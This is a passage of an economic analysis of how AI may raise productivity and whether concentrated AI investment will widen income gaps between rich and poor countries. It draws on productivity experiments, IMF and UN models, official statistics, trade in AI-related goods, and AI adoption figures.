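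Innovation is probably the most important omission. Reducing the cost of a task raises the level of productivity once, whereas faster research can raise productivity growth each year. Suppose that new ideas normally add 1 per cent a year to productivity and AI makes research a fifth more effective. That would add 0.2 percentage points a year, or 2 per cent over a decade, which is three times Acemoglu's total. Discoveries take time to reach factories and hospitals, so much of the gain might come after 2035.

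*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that AI tools already appear to be speeding up research and development. Its examples are AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow; the use of AlphaFold in protein research; and coding tools that help build better AI.

### What newer AI does to the inputs

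Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of 2023 or earlier, and most of them now look too low. The clearest case is the 23 per cent, because whether a task is worth automating depends on cost. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms alone triple models' efficiency each year. At that rate, a given job would need about a ninth as much computing after two years. Customers do not necessarily pay a ninth as much, because they tend to move to newer and larger models, but they then get more for their money.

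The estimates of labour savings are also out of date. The writing experiment used GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and the customer-service tool used a model of the same generation. These systems drafted text for a person to use. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. A saving of 27 per cent does not fit a task that a model can finish by itself, although someone still has to specify the work and check it.

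Acemoglu's discount for hard tasks has held up better than AI's success in mathematics might suggest. By hard tasks, he means those where success is difficult to measure, such as managing a team or treating a patient with several illnesses. AI has solved problems that defeated mathematicians for decades, but a proof can be checked. The Stanford HAI index for 2026 still finds the largest gains in structured work that is easy to monitor.

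All this makes 0.7 per cent a poor upper limit for how much AI could raise productivity in ten years, but it does not show that firms will realise the larger gains.

### The experiments behind the forecasts

The UN's economists cite three studies as evidence that AI already makes workers more efficient. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant, which suggested replies during chats. This let them compare agents who had the assistant with those who didn't have it yet. Agents with access resolved 14 per cent more issues per hour. Novices' rate rose by about a third, while the most experienced agents improved very little.

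Noy and Zhang (2023) ran an online experiment in which about 450 university-educated professionals wrote press releases, short reports and similar documents. Half, chosen at random, were given access to ChatGPT for the second of two tasks. They took 40 per cent less time than the others, and evaluators rated their work 18 per cent higher. The experiment was well designed, but the tasks were short and self-contained, and required little knowledge of a particular employer or client.

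(The 14 and the 40 per cent are in different units. An agent who resolves 14 per cent more issues per hour needs about 12 per cent less time for each, so Acemoglu's average should be 26 per cent instead of 27. This hardly changes the result.)

Cui and colleagues (2025) studied conditions closest to ordinary work. They combined three experiments with almost 5,000 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and another large company. Each experiment gave a random group access to the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Across the three, developers with access completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error is about 10 percentage points, so the true effect could easily be 10 or 40 per cent.

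Arnon also cites an experiment in which programmers finished a JavaScript exercise 56 per cent faster, and a study in which management consultants using GPT-4 completed 12 per cent more tasks and worked 25 per cent faster. Stanford HAI reports that marketing output rose by 50 per cent in another study, but that gains were smaller in work that required deeper reasoning. There are some signs that people who rely heavily on AI learn more slowly, which would reduce the benefit over time.

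The studies are good evidence that AI helps with the tasks they covered. Researchers chose those tasks partly because AI seemed likely to help and because they could measure the results, so the average gain across all affected work could well be smaller than the studies found, though newer models tend to raise it.

### From faster tasks to more output

More completed tasks do not necessarily mean more finished products. In software, where AI has probably changed work the most, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article.

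Bottlenecks could explain much of this. A release also requires people to decide what to build, review the code, test it and deal with customers. If writing code takes 36 per cent of the total effort and becomes 2.8 times as fast, the whole job takes

0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 = 0.77

of the original time, which allows 30 per cent more releases. The 36 per cent is an illustration, chosen to fit, but it is a believable share.

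This is a reason not to treat 26 or 180 per cent as a gain in output, but it doesn't undermine Acemoglu's formula, which already weights each task by its share of the economy. Cui and colleagues counted batches of code developers submitted, and some of that extra code may never have become software anyone uses. The weak response of downloads is more troubling, because it suggests some of the additional releases were worth little to customers.

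Outside software, many firms have hardly begun to use AI. Stanford HAI reports that 88 per cent of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but in almost every business function, under 10 per cent had deployed AI agents. Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. According to 冯, Furman divides firms into three groups. Most have yet to use AI on any scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it but have not yet benefited, so their productivity has fallen. Perhaps a tenth have learned to use it well and have gained a lot. Furman expects the others to follow, and thinks productivity would rise even if the models stopped improving today.

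The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) shows that companies increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity on earnings calls, though they have an obvious motive to do so after spending heavily on it. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) provides better evidence. It finds that productivity in the information sector has grown much faster since generative AI arrived than it usually does, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. One would expect AI to affect this sector first, but the timing alone cannot prove that AI caused the growth.

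### What the official figures show

Labour productivity in American non-farm businesses rose at an annual rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at the same rate while hours worked did not change. In manufacturing, productivity fell slightly.

Productivity growth in a single quarter is a poor guide because the quarterly numbers are volatile, as Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Growth was 2.1 per cent in the second quarter, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated it at 3.6 per cent for the third. The Bureau later revised the third-quarter figure upward, which Mutikani says a large upgrade to GDP growth had signalled. Growth over the past year is steadier, but that estimate also rose, from 2.1 per cent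 in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026) to 2.4 per cent. The 0.3-point revision is larger than the 0.2 points that Arnon expects AI to contribute in its best year. If Arnon is right, the effect of AI will be too small to see in these figures from one year to the next.

Labour productivity has grown by 2.3 per cent a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so the recent pace looks more like a recovery from a weak decade than a surge. The timing also doesn't fit AI very well, since ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has earlier causes. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

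Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, is more sceptical. 冯 reports Mihov's calculation that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, which would leave extra equipment per worker as the likely source. In July, before the strong third quarter, Mihov found that total factor productivity was falling in 2026. Philip Jefferson, the vice chair of the Federal Reserve, also sees AI mainly as a source of demand for now. Jefferson argued in November that spending on data centres is pushing up inflation, while productivity improvements that could lower prices will come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

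Official productivity data also leave out most of the value of free tools. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 Americans were getting $172 billion a year in benefits from generative AI beyond what they paid for it. That is roughly half a per cent of American GDP, and hardly any of it counts as output.

Furman estimates that AI has added about half a percentage point to American productivity in total since 2019. That is roughly a tenth of the improvement over the 2007–2019 pace, so AI would explain little of the recent pickup. But it is about three-quarters of what Acemoglu thought possible in ten years, and most firms have barely started to use the technology. The comparison with Acemoglu is loose, because Furman's figure is for labour productivity and Acemoglu's is for total factor productivity.

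## How could concentrated investment widen the gap between countries?

A productivity gain in the United States does not by itself make anyone in Bangladesh poorer, and it may make Bangladeshis richer if it lowers the price of American goods and software. Concentrated investment widens the gap in percentage terms only if it raises incomes by a larger percentage where the money goes than elsewhere, or if it harms the countries that miss out. The UN report doesn't explain how either would happen. Economists have suggested several ways, and each rests on an assumption that could be false.

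### More capital where the money is spent

Data centres raise output by adding to a country's capital. If capital earns a third of national income, AI investment that enlarges the capital stock by 3 per cent gives a one-off increase in output of about 1 per cent. AI chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a growing part of the spending only replaces old equipment.

The calculation assumes that AI investment comes on top of other investment. According to the United Nations, AI-related investment supported US growth in 2025, while investment in housing and business structures shrank. Its economists don't blame AI for the decline, but building data centres can draw electricians away from building houses.

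Poorer countries would lose out in absolute terms only if the money also came partly at their expense. In the IMF working paper *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Alonso, Berg and colleagues show how that could happen. Their model has a rich region and a poor one, with a 15-fold gap in income per person. Both produce goods with workers, ordinary capital and "robots", which include AI software as well as machines. In the basic version, the regions differ only in total factor productivity, which gives the rich region higher wages. The economists then double robot productivity in both regions and track the effects over several decades.

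The result depends on how easily robots can replace workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Firms in the model choose their robots so that

robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich region's wage ÷ poor region's wage)^σ

Suppose wages are ten times higher in the rich region. If σ is 1, firms there use ten times as many robots per worker, but robots earn the same share of income in both regions. Better robots therefore raise both regions' GDP by the same percentage, and the regions do not diverge. If σ is 3, firms in the rich region use a thousand times as many robots per worker. Better robots then do little for the poor region, which hardly uses any, while the rich region's GDP eventually rises by 39 per cent. If robots replace only less-skilled workers, the rich region's GDP rises by 23 per cent and the divergence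 is smaller.

Alonso and colleagues think σ is well above 1. In a comparison of 43 countries in 2010, manufacturing wages that were 1 per cent higher were associated with about 1.65 per cent more industrial robots per worker. This is a correlation, and it covers only industrial robots. A firm in Dhaka would need a lot of money to install one, but it can subscribe to a language model for a few dollars a month, so low wages are probably a weaker obstacle to AI software than to factory robots.

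When σ is 3, the poor region's GDP also falls for a while, because savers there send their money to the rich region, where it earns more. The interest they later receive lets the poor region consume more than it produces. The fall in GDP therefore overstates the loss to its people, or at least to those with savings. If the poor region closes its borders to capital, it avoids most of the fall in GDP but also gives up most of the later gain in consumption.

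It is far from certain that AI would draw capital out of poorer countries. In *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF working paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) get the opposite result. In their model, AI makes services such as health care and education cheaper in rich countries, which weakens those countries' currencies and helps their exports. This effect outweighs that of the extra investment, so rich countries borrow less from the rest of the world. The little evidence so far also goes against a drain. The United Nations describes capital flows to major developing economies in 2025 as robust, though the poorest countries may have fared differently.

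### Who earns the profits

When a country uses AI, much of the benefit can still go abroad. GDP counts what people and firms produce inside a country, including profits that belong to foreigners. National income excludes those profits, so it is a better measure of how much of the benefit the country keeps.

Paying a foreign company for AI doesn't necessarily widen the gap. If a Kenyan firm pays $20 for an American AI tool that saves it $100, Kenya gains $80 and the United States gains at most $20. As a percentage of national income, Kenya's gain is far larger. The payments widen the gap only if the seller can charge nearly the full value of the tool, or if foreign AI takes business from local firms. Both require the seller to have a good deal of market power.

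Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022) argue in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence* that one company can serve a very large market because AI is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. The company can also use data from its users to improve the product, which makes it hard for latecomers to catch up even if they steal the original algorithms. The economists warn of "superstar countries" that take all the profits from AI. They add that basic research used to be free to everyone because governments paid for much of it, and that this may change as private companies take the lead. Poor countries could sell their data, but the economists doubt that this would make up for their losses.

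The argument assumes that early leaders stay ahead and that AI is almost free to supply once it exists. The second assumption is less true of today's large models than of ordinary software, since every answer uses chips and electricity. Chinese developers have already shown that a lead in models can be short. Cerutti and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built an advanced model at far lower cost than its rivals and released it openly. A buyer in Mali can get a low price if several foreign AI companies compete, even if Mali can't repeat China's success. Leads in chips and data centres may last longer, because rivals can't catch up as quickly through money and clever engineering.

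### Electricity, skills and institutions

The best-known estimate of how much AI could widen the gap has little to do with where the investment goes. Cerutti and colleagues start from an assumed gain in total factor productivity and scale it for each region:

a region's gain = benchmark gain × (its preparedness × its exposure) ÷ (the benchmark country's preparedness × its exposure) × its access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could strongly affect. It is up to 60 per cent in advanced economies, 42 per cent in emerging markets and 26 per cent in low-income countries, where many people farm or do other manual work. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and trade links, and regulation. The United States scores 0.77, India 0.49 and Nigeria 0.34. Richer countries don't always score higher, as Malaysia, with 0.63, is slightly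 above Italy. In the main scenarios, all countries have the same access to AI technology.

The economists put these gains into a model of the world economy that includes trade, investment, government budgets and central banks. Nobody knows how large the productivity gain will be, so they use two versions, one assuming an American gain of 4.3 per cent over ten years and the other 1.5 per cent.

| Rise in GDP after ten years, per cent | High scenario | Low scenario |
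|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| European Union and Switzerland | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| China | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Emerging markets in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Low-income countries | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Rest of the world, mostly low-income | 2.2 | 0.7 |

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that AI "will exacerbate cross-country income inequality", though everybody gains and the extra inequality is small. In the high scenario, the ratio of American to low-income countries' GDP rises by 2.6 per cent (1.054 ÷ 1.027). If Americans would otherwise have been 30 times as rich as people in low-income countries, they would be about 31 times as rich. In the low scenario, the ratio rises by less than 1 per cent.

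Trade seems to reduce the inequality considerably. In services that countries don't trade, for example, low-income countries have an exposure of 0.47 and a preparedness of 0.35, compared with 0.67 and 0.77 in the United States. Their productivity gain in those services is therefore

(0.47 × 0.35) ÷ (0.67 × 0.77) = 0.32

of the American gain. It is below 40 per cent in the other sectors too, yet their GDP rises by half as much as American GDP. The likeliest explanation is that they also benefit from cheaper imports and from stronger demand in richer countries.

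All this depends on the assumption that a country with half the preparedness gets half the gain, a proportion that Cerutti and colleagues do not estimate. The assumption would be too pessimistic if AI could make up for scarce skills, for instance by helping a rural nurse make a diagnosis. It could be too optimistic for places with frequent power cuts, since a reliable electricity supply is not one of the index's four headings. A weak starting point doesn't always mean slow adoption. Cerutti and colleagues mention M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment system, which spread quickly partly because few people had bank accounts.

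The main scenarios support the UN's conclusion but not its reasoning. Low-income countries gain less because of their jobs and institutions, and they would still gain less if investors spread their money evenly around the world. Another scenario, closer to the UN's concern, halves the productivity gain in low-income countries and in emerging markets other than China, assuming that export controls or shortages keep advanced chips and data from them. GDP there ends up about 1 percentage point lower than in the high scenario, and the American gain is more than three times that of low-income countries. If poorer countries instead become as well prepared as the best in their group, as a different scenario assumes, the differences narrow but don't disappear.

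The UN Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence*, a report focused on Asia and the Pacific, relies on the same mechanism. It warns that countries with good connectivity, skills, computing power and regulation will capture more of the benefit. A UN Innovation Network summary with the same title puts AI readiness in the region above 70 per cent in advanced economies and below 20 per cent in fragile states. These figures describe unequal starting points, but they are not enough to predict a future income gap. UNDP also says that divergence is not inevitable and that AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual GDP growth once countries use it at scale. A boost of that size would help poorer countries catch up faster if it reached them.

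### The advantage of low wages

In the cases so far, poor countries gain less than rich ones or lose only for a time. Automation could do them lasting harm if it reduced the value of what they sell. Many countries have grown by exporting goods that take a lot of cheap labour to make, and that labour is worth less when a machine can do the work.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, show this with a simple model. The world produces goods from capital (K) and labour (L):

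output = K^α × L^(1−α)

In this model, α is the share of income that goes to capital, and the developing country owns only labour. Automation raises α, and firms adopt it if capital is plentiful enough relative to labour (K/L above 1 in the model's units). Suppose that K/L is 2 and automation raises α from 0.35 to 0.36. World output rises by 0.7 per cent, but labour's share of it falls from 65 to 64 per cent, so labour's total income falls by about 0.9 per cent. The developing country's income falls by the same percentage.

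If K/L is 10, the same change raises output by 2.3 per cent, which more than makes up for the smaller share, and the developing country gains 0.8 per cent. Below a K/L of about 4.7, it loses. Because the units are arbitrary, actual figures for capital per worker don't show which side of that threshold the world is on. The model shows that a whole country can lose, but not how likely that is.

The long-run result is more hopeful, because higher profits lead people to invest more, and workers become more productive with more capital. If capital and labour are the only inputs and interest rates return to their old level, workers must end up better off. They can lose permanently if another input, such as land or minerals, is scarce and its owners take the gains. Korinek and Stiglitz also apply the argument to countries that export natural resources. AI that saves energy would hurt oil exporters,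 although exporters of rare earth metals could do well.

Alonso and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a larger version of their model, where the poor region specialises in goods that need mostly unskilled workers. Better robots lower the price of those goods, and the poor region's GDP can fall permanently. But this result depends on their assumption that robots replace unskilled workers. If robots replaced skilled workers instead, they note, the price effect would reverse and favour the poor region.

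This assumption matters because the AI of 2026 is much better at office work than at sewing shirts, so it threatens a country that exports customer service or software more directly than one that exports clothes. Low-income countries' small share of exposed jobs limits their gains in Cerutti and colleagues' model, but it also gives them some protection. That could change if AI makes robots cheap and dexterous enough for garment factories.

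Clothing exporters have a more immediate problem with access to the American market. The United Nations reports that American tariff increases on some of the least developed countries, including Laos and Myanmar, have reached around 40 per cent, and that textiles and clothing are among the exports hit hardest. The law that gave African countries easier access to the American market expired in September 2025.

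### Convergence was already slowing

The slowdown in convergence in 2022–2025 came too early for AI to have caused much of it. Income per person grew more slowly than before in developing economies and slightly faster in developed ones. By Furman's estimate, though, AI had added only a little to productivity even in the United States. The UN's economists point to older problems such as weak investment, high debt and tight government budgets.

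The slowdown in the least developed countries was also probably milder than it looked in January. The January report put their growth at 2.9 per cent in 2024 and 3.9 per cent in 2025, but the United Nations revised these figures to 4.3 and 4.6 per cent in its mid-year update. If nothing else changed, the revision adds about half a percentage point to average growth over the four years. Growth was still below the 5.3 per cent average of 2010–2019.

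Extreme poverty is falling slowly. According to the United Nations, 839 million people lived on less than $3 a day in 2024 and 831 million in 2025. At that rate, ending extreme poverty would take about a century. The poorest people increasingly live in sub-Saharan Africa and in countries affected by conflict. These figures count people below a fixed line, so they don't show whether the gap with rich countries is growing, which can happen even while a country reduces poverty.

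### What AI would do to ten years of catching up

The size of the AI effect only means something next to the growth that is happening anyway. Suppose that the January forecasts for 2026 continued for ten years, with growth of 4.2 per cent in developing economies and 1.6 per cent in developed ones. The output of developing economies relative to that of developed ones would change by a factor of

(1.042 ÷ 1.016)^10 = 1.29

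which is a rise of 29 per cent. Now add an AI gain of 1.5 per cent, the higher of the two estimates in the UN report, and give all of it to the developed economies. The factor becomes 1.29 ÷ 1.015 = 1.27. Developing economies still catch up by 27 per cent.

This makes things look better than they are for many poor countries, because China and India account for much of the growth in the developing group and total output ignores population. The January forecast for growth in the least developed countries was 4.6 per cent. Assuming their population grows by 2.2 per cent a year and that of developed economies by 0.2 per cent, income per person grows by about 2.35 per cent and 1.4 per cent respectively. Over ten years, income per person in the least developed countries then rises by only 10 per cent relative to developed economies, or 8 per cent with the same AI gain. For Africa as a whole, with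 forecast growth of 4.0 per cent and assumed population growth of 2.3 per cent, the relative rise is 3 per cent.

| Catch-up over ten years, per cent | Developing economies, total output | Least developed countries, per person | Africa, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI gain | 29 | 10 | 3 |
| 1.5 per cent, all in developed economies | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| 5.4 per cent in developed economies, 2.7 per cent elsewhere | 25 | 7 | 0 |
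| 6.8 per cent, all in developed economies | 21 | 3 | −4 |
| 16 per cent, all in developed economies | 11 | −5 | −12 |

The third row uses the American and low-income figures from Cerutti and colleagues' high scenario. The 6.8 per cent is Aghion and Bunel's median estimate, from a range of 0.7 to 12.4 per cent. The 16 per cent is Goldman Sachs's forecast. Some of these figures are productivity gains rather than GDP gains. GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would invest in response. In Cerutti and colleagues' model, a productivity gain of 4.3 per cent raises American GDP by 5.4 per cent.

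Whether the UN's claim is true depends on what "exacerbating existing disparities" means. If it means that poorer countries catch up more slowly than they would have without AI, the claim is quite likely to be true, because almost any unequal gain is enough, though the effect could be too small to notice. If it means that the gap grows in dollars, the claim is nearly useless as a warning about AI, because that gap would grow anyway.

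In the most demanding sense, the gap widens only if poorer countries fall further behind in relative terms. For this to happen to developing countries as a whole, AI would have to add about 29 per cent to the output of developed economies in ten years and nothing elsewhere. That is 2.6 percentage points a year, well above even the Goldman Sachs forecast. For the least developed countries, the threshold is about 10 per cent, which some optimistic forecasts exceed. But if these countries gained half as much from AI as rich countries, as in Cerutti and colleagues' model, the threshold would rise to about 22 per cent. Much smaller AI gains in developed economies could stop Africa from catching up, because it is barely catching up now. Some parts of Africa are probably falling behind already, such as southern Africa, where forecast growth is 2.0 per cent.

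The gap could also widen without a large AI boom in rich countries if AI did enough damage to poor countries' economies. The loss of exports, profits and investment would have to cut the least developed countries' growth by about 0.9 percentage points a year to stop them from catching up. That is a large drop, but not much larger than a recent one that had little to do with AI. In 2025, their growth was 0.7 points below its 2010–2019 average.

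Ten years may also be too short to judge by. In 1800 income per person in Britain was about five times that of Mali, and today it is about 25 times, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). Both countries became richer. The Center for Global Development's *A New Industrial Revolution* makes the same point about the whole world, where nearly every country gained from industrialisation but inequality is almost twice what it was in the early 1800s. A difference in growth of only about 0.7 percentage points a year, sustained for more than two centuries, widened the gap between Britain and Mali this much. An AI advantage of that size could eventually matter more than anything in the table if it lasted. The temporary boost that Arnon forecasts would not produce such a divergence. That would require something like AI that keeps speeding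 up research in the leading countries while the results reach others slowly.

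## What gains reach countries that invest little in AI?

The UN's economists infer that the benefits of AI could be unequal because investment in it is unequal. The main objection is that a country can benefit from a technology it did not pay to build. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) contains the fullest version of this objection. It points out that the countries that gained most from steam power, electricity and computers were not always the ones that developed them.

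A country with hardly any AI companies can still gain if it sells things the AI boom needs, such as servers, memory chips and copper, or if its people use AI in their work. Sales have already brought large gains, but only to a few countries, mostly in Asia. AI use has spread to far more countries, though there is little evidence so far that it has made any of them richer.

### Selling to the AI boom

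The World Trade Organization (WTO) classes about a hundred product lines as AI-related, including semiconductors, servers and telecommunications equipment. Trade in these goods reached $1.92 trillion in the first half of 2025, almost 20 per cent more than a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *WTO Says AI-Related Goods Drove 43% of Global Trade Growth*. Trade in other goods grew by less than 4 per cent. AI-related goods made up 15 per cent of world trade but 43 per cent of its growth. The category includes goods with other uses, since many of the same chips go into phones and cars.

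In April 2025 the Trump administration largely spared these goods from the tariffs it had just announced on most imports, exempting computers, smartphones, chips and chip-making equipment. World goods trade grew by 4.6 per cent in 2025, compared with the WTO's forecast of 2.4 per cent. Onyango, writing for the Kenyan outlet Science Africa, reports that the WTO attributes this to the exemptions, the delay of new tariffs until August, limited retaliation and demand for AI goods. The exemptions favoured countries that already made more advanced products. For example, servers from Taiwan were exempt from the new tariffs, while shirts from Laos faced a rate of around 40 per cent.

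Trade in AI goods then accelerated, growing by 16 per cent in 2024, 31 per cent in 2025 and 67 per cent in the first half of 2026, the WTO's chief economist, Robert Staiger, said in an October interview (冯, 2026, *押宝AI爆发式增长，WTO首席经济学家解析关税为何对全球贸易冲击有限？*). The value of all goods trade grew by 15 per cent in that half-year, and AI goods accounted for 47 per cent of that growth.

The WTO's March estimate for 2025 was lower, at 21.9 per cent, according to eTrade for all, a partnership that UNCTAD leads. The likeliest reason is that Staiger was using a shorter list of products. Goods that grow by 67 per cent and supply 47 per cent of total growth of 15 per cent must have started with a share of

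0.47 × 15 ÷ 67 = 0.105

or about a tenth of world goods trade, whereas the longer list covered 15 per cent or more. Some of the increase may also be higher chip prices. The WTO has no figures for the volume of AI goods traded, as Xinhua's *WTO says global goods trade growth exceeds expectations in Q1* (2026) notes. But even the lower estimate for 2025 is several times the growth of other trade.

The WTO expects world goods trade to grow by 3.9 per cent in 2026 and AI exports to more than make up for the disruption in the Middle East (Ruberry, 2026, *AI export growth will offset trade disruptions this year, WTO says*).

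### Which exporters gained

Asia's export volumes rose 12.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, while world trade rose 3.2 per cent, Xinhua reports. Much of this came from Asian countries selling AI parts to each other. In the second quarter, East and South-East Asia accounted for more than half of the worldwide growth in AI-related exports, according to 冯.

Taiwan, the most striking winner, has overtaken mainland China as a supplier of goods to the United States, according to Thailand Business News' *AI Hardware Boom Reshapes Global Trade as Taiwan Overtakes China* (2026). South Korea and Japan have also benefited from demand for semiconductors and electronics, according to 程's summary of UNCTAD's October report. Strong AI-related exports led the World Bank to expect faster growth of 4.5 per cent in East Asia and the Pacific this year, according to International Business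 Times' *East Asia Is Getting An AI Export Boost* (2026), though the Bank warned that the boom was uneven.

About half of the world's exports of products used to build AI systems come from developing countries. This addresses the worry about poor countries better than the success of Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are rich. The World Bank lists China, Mexico, Malaysia, Vietnam and Thailand as the largest of these developing-country exporters, in that order. Mexico is not among the fifteen countries that receive the most private AI investment, so its exports show that a country can earn a lot from the boom while its own AI companies raise very little.

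Export figures exaggerate these earnings, though, because a country keeps only the value it adds. Thailand's AI-related exports grew by 54 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. But imported parts and materials make up 68 per cent of the value of what the top 1 per cent of exporters sell, according to Thai PBS's *กระแส AI ดันส่งออกพุ่ง แต่ไทยก้าวไม่พ้น ฐานประกอบสินค้า* (2026). Of every $100 these firms earn abroad, only $32 pays for Thai wages, suppliers, taxes and profits, and some of the profits belong to foreign owners. Thailand would therefore need about three times as much export growth to gain as much as a country that made everything itself.

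Assembly can lead to higher-value work. Malaysia spent decades assembling and manufacturing chips before the Malaysian company SkyeChip launched the country's first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025, though this is only one product. UNCTAD finds that China, the United States, South Korea and Taiwan still create most of the value in the supply chain. According to 程, it attributes 67 per cent of that value to Nvidia alone.

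The gains of mineral producers are harder to measure. Developing countries mine several minerals used in chips and data centres, but copper and cobalt are also used in power grids and electric cars, so AI does not account for all the growth in their exports.

### Which exporters did not gain

UNCTAD's *Global Trade Update (December 2026)* describes this year's growth in trade as concentrated. *Agricultural and traditional manufacturing trade stagnates as AI fuels global trade boom* (Das, 2026) reports that trade in farm products and traditional manufactures has stagnated during the AI boom. These are the goods that most of the poorest countries sell. Selling services instead would require no factories, but the least developed countries are also falling behind in that market, according to UNCTAD's *Digital services exports are growing fast* (2026).

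The total value of trade is a poor measure of who is better off. UNCTAD expects world trade to reach about $41 trillion in 2026, up more than $5 trillion, or about 14 per cent. But the volume of trade should grow by only 4.6 per cent, according to the World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, so about two-thirds of the record increase comes from higher prices or changes in exchange rates. Higher oil prices, for example, raise the value of world trade but make countries that import their oil poorer.

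It may also be getting harder for other countries to share in these gains. Anastasia Nesvetailova, a senior UNCTAD official, says that low labour costs and similar traditional concerns now drive "only a fraction" of corporate investment, and that the strategic sectors have high and rising barriers to entry. Global Issues' *Global trade reaches record $35 trillion despite conflicts* (2026) lists export controls, investment screening and conditions on supply chains among the barriers. Mexico, Malaysia and Thailand had large electronics industries before the boom began, so a country with no electronics industry, such as Malawi, can't easily follow them.

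Rowley (2026), in *Don’t expect the rising tide of AI to lift all boats*, also expects economies outside the technology supply chain to fall behind, and adds that those inside it depend on an investment boom that could end. Staiger likewise warns that trade would slow if AI investment did. There was no sign of such a slowdown by October. The WTO expected spending on AI infrastructure to grow by at least 30 per cent in 2026, and market analysts predicted another 10 to 20 per cent in 2027, according to 冯.

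Judging by trade, the objection to the UN's inference is correct for perhaps a dozen economies and weak for the rest. Africa and the least developed countries are catching up with rich countries most slowly, and they have exported the least to supply the AI boom.

### The forecast of 40 per cent more trade

AI could also increase trade in goods and services unrelated to chips. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2025* estimates that AI could raise the value of world trade by nearly 40 per cent by 2040. Part of the increase would come from higher productivity, which gives countries more to sell, and the rest from lower trading costs, for example if software made it cheaper to translate contracts or complete customs forms.

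The figure of "nearly 40 per cent" is a generous rounding of the 34 to 37 per cent rise in trade across the scenarios that the WTO's economists simulated. Spread over fifteen years, a 37 per cent rise is about 2.1 per cent a year. That would be a very large addition to world trade growth, which averaged 4.5 per cent a year in the 2010s.

The scenarios differ in how far poorer countries catch up in policy and technology. In one, "basic AI" that helps low- and medium-skilled workers plays a greater role than "advanced AI", which mostly benefits the highly skilled. eTrade for all explains that this slightly reduces the average productivity gain in rich countries, because they rely more on highly skilled labour. In another scenario, countries that are less productive in AI services partly catch up with the leaders.

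World trade rises by almost the same amount in all of these scenarios, so the forecast total tells us very little about whether poor countries would share in the growth. The WTO says broad gains depend on better digital infrastructure, investment in skills and an open, predictable trading system. The last condition already looks doubtful, given the tariffs and export controls of the past two years. Most countries import what they need for AI, from chips to cloud services, according to WITA, a Washington trade association. Trade barriers can therefore make AI more expensive to use as well as to build.

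### How many people use AI

Estimates of AI use in poor countries vary enormously, mainly because they count different things.

According to the World Bank, which gives the most detailed breakdown by income, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. The gap is even wider across whole populations, because only about a quarter of people in low-income countries are online. Fewer than two in a thousand people in those countries used ChatGPT, compared with more than 200 in a thousand in high-income countries.

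These shares must have risen since, as OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. OpenAI has reported that by May 2025 ChatGPT was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But even if use quadrupled from 0.7 per cent in low-income countries and did not grow in rich ones, the rich countries' share would still be nearly nine times as high.

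Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people who use any generative AI product, including ChatGPT's rivals. It put the share at 24.7 per cent in the Global North and 14.1 per cent in the Global South in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9 and 13.1 per cent in the first half. Microsoft described this as a widening divide, and the gap did grow in percentage points, but the ratio between the two shares stayed at about 1.75. The Global South is also too broad a group to show what is happening in the poorest countries.

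Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, compares each country's share of Claude use with its share of the world's working-age population. A score of 1 means average use per person. In Anthropic's September 2025 figures, Israel scored 7 and India 0.27, and countries with 1 per cent more income per person had about 0.7 per cent more use per person. Claude is popular with programmers and less well known than ChatGPT, so these scores probably show a wider gap between countries than a count of all AI users would.

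| Who counts | What they count | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, April 2025 | Internet users who had adopted ChatGPT | Nearly 25 per cent | 5.8, 4.7 and 0.7 per cent, in order of falling income |
| Microsoft, late 2025 | Working-age people using any generative AI | 24.7 per cent | 14.1 per cent |
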